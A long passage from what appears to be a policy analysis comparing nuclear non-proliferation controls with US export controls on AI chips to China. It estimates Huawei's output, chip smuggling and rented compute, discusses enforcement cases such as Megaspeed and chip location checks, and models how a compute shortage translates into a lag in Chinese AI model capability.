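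Iraq shows how controls can slow a programme while hiding it. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq spent billions of dollars trying one enrichment method after another. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought success would depend on a foreign government supplying a reactor. But Iraq was working in secret, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its programme.

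If centrifuges are as easy to build as Kemp says, the main reason there are only nine nuclear states must be that most governments do not want the bomb. Kemp accepts this, and says most countries with centrifuges were satisfied to know they could build a bomb. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) likewise finds that countries able to make fissile material have usually delayed building a bomb or decided against it.

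### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home at the end of 1975. When France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant in 1978, Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment. It bought many centrifuge parts from European firms, often choosing ones not yet on any control list. Between 1987 and 2002, Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

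Khan's network is the best-known failure of nuclear export controls, but the political scientist Alexander Montgomery thinks it helped its customers much less than people assume. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he points out that Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole. The plans were incomplete, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions, which engineers usually learn through practice.

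Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to copy the stolen one, and Kemp estimates that this took six years. Countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Montgomery concludes that foreign help can slow a programme down. The comparison probably exaggerates the delay, because some of the other countries had stronger industries than Pakistan. Pakistan's eventual success also owed a great deal to Chinese help.

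Libya bought equipment from 1997 but never got a plant working. British and American intelligence agencies knew about the shipments by 2000, and in 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* stopped with centrifuge parts on board, which they had tracked from the factory. Libya gave up its programme that December. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, discovering one buyer helped investigators recognise the others.

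North Korea did better. It chose a superior Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, which allowed it to build a larger arsenal. But its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan did not speed up that test.

Montgomery's description of the overall result as a success for non-proliferation seems too generous in Iran's case. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium until 2006, so the technology spread slowly. But once Iran could make its own centrifuges, export controls had much less effect. A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran's enrichment, but after the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran expanded it.

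By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran still had no bomb nearly four decades after Khan's first sale, but it had come close enough that Israel attacked its nuclear sites that month and the United States bombed three of them.

### Guarantees, sanctions, force and norms

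Withholding technology was only one way the United States and others tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They also protected allies, punished offenders, bombed nuclear facilities and encouraged the view that a respectable country does not build a bomb.

Protection by a nuclear-armed ally probably mattered a great deal. In Kroenig's main model, a country with such an ally was about 83% less likely to acquire the bomb in a given year, although the estimate is imprecise. A few governments saw no use for a bomb. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

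The evidence on sanctions and force is mixed. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, used more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries from 1945 to 2012 to study why governments give up weapons programmes. She found that reducing a government's desire for a bomb worked better than reducing its ability to build one, and that the most common forms of coercion were more likely to backfire than to succeed. But the threat of sanctions may most affect governments that never start a programme, and a study of programmes that ended would miss those governments.

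The effect of norms is the hardest to test. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by signing.

The countries that sought the bomb and failed to get it roughly show how much the supply restrictions could have achieved. Miller lists 17 countries that sought a bomb between 1954 and 2009, of which seven got one. Of the other ten, Australia lost interest before the suppliers' group existed. Argentina and Brazil learned to enrich uranium in the 1980s despite the restrictions, then stopped for political reasons. That leaves seven countries that the restrictions could have helped stop: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan.

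Most of those seven countries also faced another strong pressure. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, Libya spent years under sanctions, and Iran faced sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing. Restrictions on technology do not explain these cases on their own, though they may have delayed a programme long enough for something else to stop it. They may also have discouraged other governments from trying at all, but nobody can count how many.

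No statistical method can fully separate these influences, because governments strengthened most of them in the same decade and each made the others more effective. Gheorghe argues that sanctions and bombing achieve little if the target can buy a replacement plant. Refusing to sell also achieves little against a determined country with capable engineers, unless someone uses the extra years to persuade it to stop. The evidence supports crediting the controls with a delay of several years in countries with weak industries, and perhaps a decisive one in a few, but not with most of the gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine.

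## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

Researchers can count the countries that have nuclear weapons, but chip controls only change how much computing power (compute) a country has. Chinese companies get compute by making chips, importing them under licence, smuggling them and renting them abroad. Huawei has also obtained parts made in Taiwan through intermediaries. No government publishes a full count of any of these sources.

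Researchers usually convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3. The measure ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e by this measure, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who got about 60% of an H100's performance from it.

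### Huawei's output

In December 2025 McGuire forecast that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, on assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. He projected that Huawei's output would rise from 800,000 chips to four million, but its share would still fall because he expected Nvidia to make more chips and much better ones.

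The best check on the 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), updated in September, has these median estimates for the year:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100e | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's share is just under 4%, and it reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges. McGuire's forecast of the share has therefore held up well. He assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which he said was double the highest public estimates, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. His assumption of two million for 2026 looks too high.

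Estimates of Huawei's production vary a lot because outsiders infer it from the company's supplies. The Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. Epoch AI bases its estimate on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, Huawei can obtain. A shortage of HBM limits production more than anything else. An unknown stockpile would make the estimate too low, and poor manufacturing would make it too high.

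Huawei's expected revenue is another rough check. The company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. If it sold 1.5 million chips, that would be $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the best model. Either most of the chips are far cheaper than the best model, or Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million this year.

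Much of the 2026 output also depends on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to replace. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. By its estimate, the 1.5 million chips divide as follows:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
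| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units but over 40% of the computing power, because they include the older 910C, which has a higher rated speed than the new models. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. McGuire's figure of 2% for 2027 therefore assumes that Huawei finds more memory or sells more chips without HBM.

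Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise Huawei's output, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's model, even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Why better factories are hard to replace

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors for Huawei's newest chips. The United States and its allies do not let it buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia is moving to.

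SMIC also wastes more of what it makes. A commentary from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis puts the cost of its best process at 40–50% above that of the Taiwanese equivalent, and its yield, the share of chips that work, at about a third of the Taiwanese yield. A simple model shows why this hurts AI chips in particular. If defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) without a defect is

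yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. AI chips need large dies. With an illustrative D of 0.2, a die of 665 square millimetres has a yield of 26%, and one of 400 has a yield of 45%. Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in the Ascend 910C and the newer 950. Huawei probably shrank the die for this reason, and it accepted a slower chip in exchange.

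Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It can build large systems this way, but not many. Its AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Dies from Taiwan

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is not allowed to make advanced chips for it. But McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die matching one Sophgo had ordered was found in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

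Each 910C uses two dies, so three million dies could make up to 1.5 million chips, or about 1.2 million H100e, if every die worked and Huawei found enough memory. That is more than Huawei's production for 2026. Adding these chips to Huawei's output would double-count some of them, because most estimates of that output already include the chips Huawei built with the dies. Some of what looks like Chinese production therefore resulted from a failure of the controls.

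### Licensed imports

Legal imports should be the easiest source to measure, since Nvidia reports its sales. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. These chips amount to only about 220,000 H100e, because an H20 has much less computing power than an H100.

The 879,868 H200 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year. But Beijing let in only about 10,000 for each of several large companies, so probably only tens of thousands had arrived by November. Reports that 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong are uncertain, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October equal only about 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Most of the 600,000 would have had to come from other quarters or other sellers.

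### Smuggling

Smugglers buy chips legally, usually in the United States or South-East Asia, and send them to China without a licence. Reselling the chips inside China does not break Chinese law, so dozens of dealers advertise fairly openly. Researchers can therefore study both the cases in which chips leave the legal trade and the Chinese market where they are resold.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Its 2025 report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the AI training computing power China acquired that year.

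Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers smuggling up to the end of 2025 and gives higher estimates. Its median estimates are 160,000 H100e smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. It puts the total at about 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By 2025, more smugglers were dealing in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of two or more H100s.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI found public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e. A simplified version of its calculation is

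smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China, and investigators and journalists detect 25% of all smuggling, the total is 564,000 H100e. The total is 1.4 million if they detect 10%, and 176,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

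Epoch AI estimated the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the cases. The similarity of the two medians adds only limited confidence, because both ranges are very wide and the dealer calculation uses much of CNAS's method and data. Averaging two such skewed distributions also raises the combined median.

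Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Value before resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | about $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | $140 million |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | not given |
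| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | not given |

The largest American prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. But in the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI allows that the true figure could be as low as half of the $2.5 billion. The Hao Global figure is more certain, because it comes from a plea agreement and covers only chips believed to have reached China. Megaspeed has not been convicted of anything, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of its chips went to China.

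Customs records provide separate evidence consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to mislead Malaysian customs but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs, which could explain the $3.2 billion gap. Some of the gap may instead come from differences in how countries classify goods and record their origin.

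### Renting, and the Megaspeed case

Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, and nobody had to report it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, could only place the amount between 670,000 and nine million H100e. The upper limit is the capacity of the big American cloud companies minus what American AI developers rent. Customers everywhere else also use the remainder, so the true figure is almost certainly far below nine million.

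ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all of China's compute, including rented chips, and puts the total in spring 2026 at a little under three million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague of its author estimated 2.8 million from the amount of AI work that Chinese companies seemed to be doing. The two did not compare figures beforehand, but the colleague admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

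The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia took its own inventory of the sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage, or in places the inventory did not cover. If they are in China, they count as smuggled, while the 86,000 that Nvidia found may be serving Chinese customers lawfully.

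The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about servers, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company.

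Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, saying that its business is lawful and that it complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that four agencies wanted Megaspeed listed and the Commerce Department did not. The listing came only after the Nvidia chief executive's resignation had made the case front-page news, which suggests that political attention influenced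 the decision more than the evidence did.

### Inspectors

BIS is a small agency for work on this scale. In recent years it has had roughly 500 to 600 employees and handled close to 40,000 licence applications a year for goods of every kind. About a dozen export control officers worked abroad, and for much of that time a single officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia. BIS makes more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, in which someone visits a buyer to see whether the goods are at the location given in the paperwork.

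An end-use check can be quite powerful when inspectors have a full list of what the seller shipped. If a fraction f of the machines is missing and an inspector looks for k of them at random, the chance of noticing at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^k

At Megaspeed, f would be 37% (50,000 of 136,000), so looking for only ten processors would reveal a gap about 99% of the time. A gap gives investigators a place to start, though it doesn't prove smuggling. The hard part is reaching the right building with the right list before the chips are gone.

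Smugglers have also learned to prepare for inspections. The scheme in the Supermicro indictment involved relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse, and the Asia Society commentary argues that a system built on paper declarations will keep failing against such simple tricks. An inspection also doesn't prove that the machines will stay where they were inspected. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, and Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

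American officers can visit a buyer in China only if the Chinese commerce ministry cooperates. Since October 2022 BIS has threatened to blacklist companies whose government blocks a check for too long, which gives Beijing a reason to allow some checks. But Tang and Tran note that a buyer can move chips after a visit or hide the real user behind a shell company. The conditions on H200 sales are therefore hard to enforce once the chips have arrived.

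### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want chips to help with this. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so

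greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore over fibre within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. A radio link could be somewhat faster than fibre, so a careful system would allow for 150 kilometres per millisecond of reply time.

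A slow reply shows much less, because congested networks and indirect cables add delay, and an owner can add more on purpose. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could therefore come from either city. Nobody can make the signal arrive sooner, so the method can prove that a chip is near a trusted server, but not that it is far from one. Officials would need servers close to every large data centre, and even then they could not tell whether a chip was in Hong Kong or in neighbouring Shenzhen.

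A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it doesn't answer. A missing answer is suspicious, but it can have innocent causes, such as repairs or a secure network that is cut off from the internet. A more skilled smuggler might extract the secret key and use it to answer from another device in Singapore, so the scheme depends on how well the key is protected. Location checks also do nothing about renting, because a chip in Johor gives the right answer even when all its users are in Shenzhen.

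Members of the working group that Tang and Tran convened value the method mainly for deciding which cases to investigate first. An agency with only a handful of officers abroad could start with the chips that had stopped responding or turned up in the wrong country. Nvidia's existing software seems to work only on Blackwell-generation chips, so it would not find the older chips that smugglers have already moved. Nvidia also says the software cannot disable a chip.

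### Adding up the two countries' compute

The estimates for each source cover different periods and partly overlap.

| Source | Period | H100e | Range or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 2026 | 880,000 | At most about 6% of Nvidia's output |
| Huawei dies made by TSMC | 2023–24 | Up to 1.2 million | Largely counted in Huawei's output |
| Licensed H20s | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | Based on reported sales |
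| Licensed H200s and similar | 2026 | Probably tens of thousands | 880,000 approved by May |
| Smuggled chips | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented chips | Spring 2026 | Unknown | 670,000 to 9 million |

Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own production, or about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. Its later work with customs records gives a similar result. It found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so those shares would be 14.4 million and 2 million, respectively.

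The gap has grown since then. Huawei's output for 2026 and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring China's total to just over three million. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output stays in the United States, the American total will pass 30 million, even without counting the chips Google designs for itself.

How much of this gap comes from the controls depends on what China would have bought without them. McGuire's figure for Nvidia's revenue from China before the controls, 20–25%, is a possible guide. If China had instead ended up with that share of the world's computing power, and everyone else had divided the rest in the same proportions as now, the position at the end of 2025 would have been as follows, in millions of H100e:

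| | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2.0 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| China with 20% | 4.0 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| China with 25% | 5.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |

On these assumptions, the controls explain between 29% and 44% of the gap. This range assumes that the world's supply of chips is fixed, so every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. If Nvidia could have made extra chips for China, the American total would not have changed, and the controls would explain only 16–24%.

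Most of the gap would then come from American companies spending more. McGuire reports that the big American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, very close to the ratio of the two countries' computing power. He thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get the chips, and if so, the controls explain more of the gap than the table suggests. The old revenue share included chips for video games and other uses, which on its own would make the table overstate the effect of the controls. The table also leaves out what SMIC might have produced with the best machines, which would add to that effect.

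On these figures, the controls had kept two to three million H100e out of China by the end of 2025. Chinese companies made up for some of this by renting compute outside China. ChinaTalk's total exceeds the number of chips in China by somewhat less than a million, and most of that difference is probably rented. Chinese companies were therefore short of perhaps one to two million H100e that they could otherwise have used, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 could increase that shortage.

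## Does holding back chips hold back AI?

By the end of 2026 China will probably have about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, yet its best models are only months behind the best American ones. A country without enough nuclear material for a bomb can't build one, but a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips can still train a useful model, even if it is weaker or comes later.

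### Chips and fissile material

Nuclear bombs and advanced AI models both require a scarce physical input that few countries can produce. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider this an important similarity but think the two technologies differ in most other ways. A comparison of the technologies' properties largely supports their view.

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Similar? |
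|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small group of countries | One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones | Yes |
| Physical and countable | Inspectors weigh it | Each chip has a serial number | Yes |
| Detectable in use | Dust in a plant shows how far it has enriched uranium | Power use reveals a data centre but not its work | Partly |
| Used up | A bomb consumes it, but in storage it lasts for centuries | Reusable, but out of date within years | No |
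| Threshold of danger | About 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium for one bomb | None known | No |
| Line between civilian and military use | Enrichment level, for uranium | None in the hardware | No |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs more material | Copying a model costs almost nothing | No |

A data centre with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation draws roughly 140 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. But a data centre training a hacking tool looks the same from outside as one training a weather model.

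Reprocessing can supply reactor fuel, so Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly peaceful and military nuclear technology can be separated when they describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. Still, inspectors can measure whether a plant has enriched uranium to 5% or 90%, and no similar measurement of a chip separates harmless work from dangerous work. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. A limit on chips therefore affects much more harmless activity than a limit on enrichment plants.

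Chips are harder to control because one cluster can train many models, but chips also fall behind the frontier quickly. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.2 times a year, a cluster that can handle the largest run today will be about one-eighteenth of the necessary size in two years. A country that stockpiled plutonium 30 years ago can still build bombs with it, while a country that stockpiles chips has to keep buying more to stay at the frontier. Unlike fissile-material controls, chip controls can therefore hurt a buyer that already has a large stockpile.

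The lack of a threshold matters most because it means a shortage of chips cannot prevent a country from having AI. The controls can only affect how good its models are, when it gets them and how widely it can use them.

### How chips become capability

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

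If 10,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

More operations make a model better at predicting text, but with diminishing returns. Researchers have found that prediction error falls roughly as a power of the amount of compute, C:

error ∝ C^(−α)

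If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute reduces the error by only 11%. Small improvements can still matter a lot, because some abilities appear fairly suddenly. A modest increase in compute took language models from being unable to add three-digit numbers to doing it well.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

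p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means that the cost fell by a factor of almost four each year. Matching GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost a tenth as much two years later, or about a third as much each year.

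This has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can do it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer, including the leader, can also train a better model with the same money, which they call the performance effect. A follower can therefore match last year's best model and still be behind the leader.

If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader stops improving once it gets there and the others catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. The lead grows if the leader raises its spending faster than everyone else or keeps its best methods secret.

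Estimates from Epoch AI show that better methods are valuable and that compute is a limited measure of ability. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Model | Developer's country | Released | Training operations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
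| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-4, yet R1 scored far higher. Grok 4 took over 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, but the margins of error of their scores overlap. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even large errors in them would not make compute a good predictor of rank in this table. Besides the final training run, developers also need chips to run experiments and serve paying customers.

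### From a shortage to a delay

An earlier calculation turned a tenfold gap in compute into a delay of 19 months, but it left out better methods. Suppose that frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that methods improve by a factor of m each year for everyone. The leader's effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, then grows by g × m a year. A rival with 1/R as much compute, growing at the same rate, reaches the leader's present level after

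lag in years = ln R / ln(g × m)

With g = 4.2 and m = 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 12.6 each year. A rival with a tenth of the compute is then ln 10 / ln 12.6 ≈ 0.91 years behind, or about 11 months, and a rival with a fifth is about eight months behind.

The estimate assumes that both sides learn of new methods at once, use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to training. Changing the rates does not change the estimate much, as the table shows. The second row uses the older trends that Pilz and colleagues cite, in which compute doubles every six months and the compute needed for image recognition halves every nine.

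| Compute growth a year (g) | Gain from methods a year (m) | Lag with a fifth of the compute | Lag with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 3 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 2.5 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 | 11 months | 15 months |
| 4.2 | 10 | 5 months | 7 months |

Recent progress is closer to the last row, or even faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. If the score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and the factor of 12.6 describes the slower pace, then a tenfold shortage now costs

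11 × 6 / 14 = about 5 months

This update is rough, since nobody has shown that the index follows that rule, but it explains why a burst of new methods shortens the lag if everyone can use them.

The formula can also estimate how much of the lag comes from the chip controls. At the end of 2025 the United States had about seven times as much compute as China, and without controls it might have had only 2.4 to 3.2 times as much. At the older pace of progress, those ratios give lags of about nine months with controls and four to five and a half months without them. The controls would account for four or five months of the lag at that pace, or about two months at the faster pace.

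The lag stays constant only if the rival's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could add no more, better methods alone would take it to the leader's present level in 25 months. For the level the leader reaches a year from now, the lag would be 41 months. How fast China can add chips therefore matters more than how many it has now.

### Measured gaps

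Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its score on Epoch AI's index falls between those of two American models released in March and April of that year, so it was about seven months behind. Based on the compute estimate for GPT-5, Moonshot used about one-sixteenth as much compute as OpenAI. For that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of 13 months at the older pace and about six months at the faster one.

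CAISI published a more detailed comparison in May. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks up when an American model first had the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

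DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only about two months. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, or train the model to do well on well-known ones. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and kept some of the tests private. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored at least 96% on three mathematics tests, so close to the maximum that those tests are a poor measure of the gap.

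Later Chinese models were closer to American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was about as good overall as an American model released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched one released four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Epoch AI's estimate doesn't compare countries directly.

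Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and how it compares with the best American models depends heavily on the choice of test. Many observers concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to web design tests in which Kimi K3 beat the best American models on sale. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) showed that it was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards office tasks and short programming jobs, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index.

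Hacking tests showed a wider gap. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on a target. The best American models did so in 20 of the tasks.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A rival government may care more about how long it will take to match today's leader. On the July trends, scaling01 expected Chinese models to need about 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the general index. In hacking, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched it after about four months, in August. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that nobody can still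 assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

By autumn, commentators disagreed even about whether the gap was shrinking. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the smallest on record. But a small difference in scores can be misleading, because a model that gets 96% of answers right makes four times as many mistakes as one that gets 99%. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, citing the chip controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying.

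Public comparisons can also miss part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. American companies test their models for longer before release than Chinese companies do, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of the lead.

### What Chinese developers say about chips
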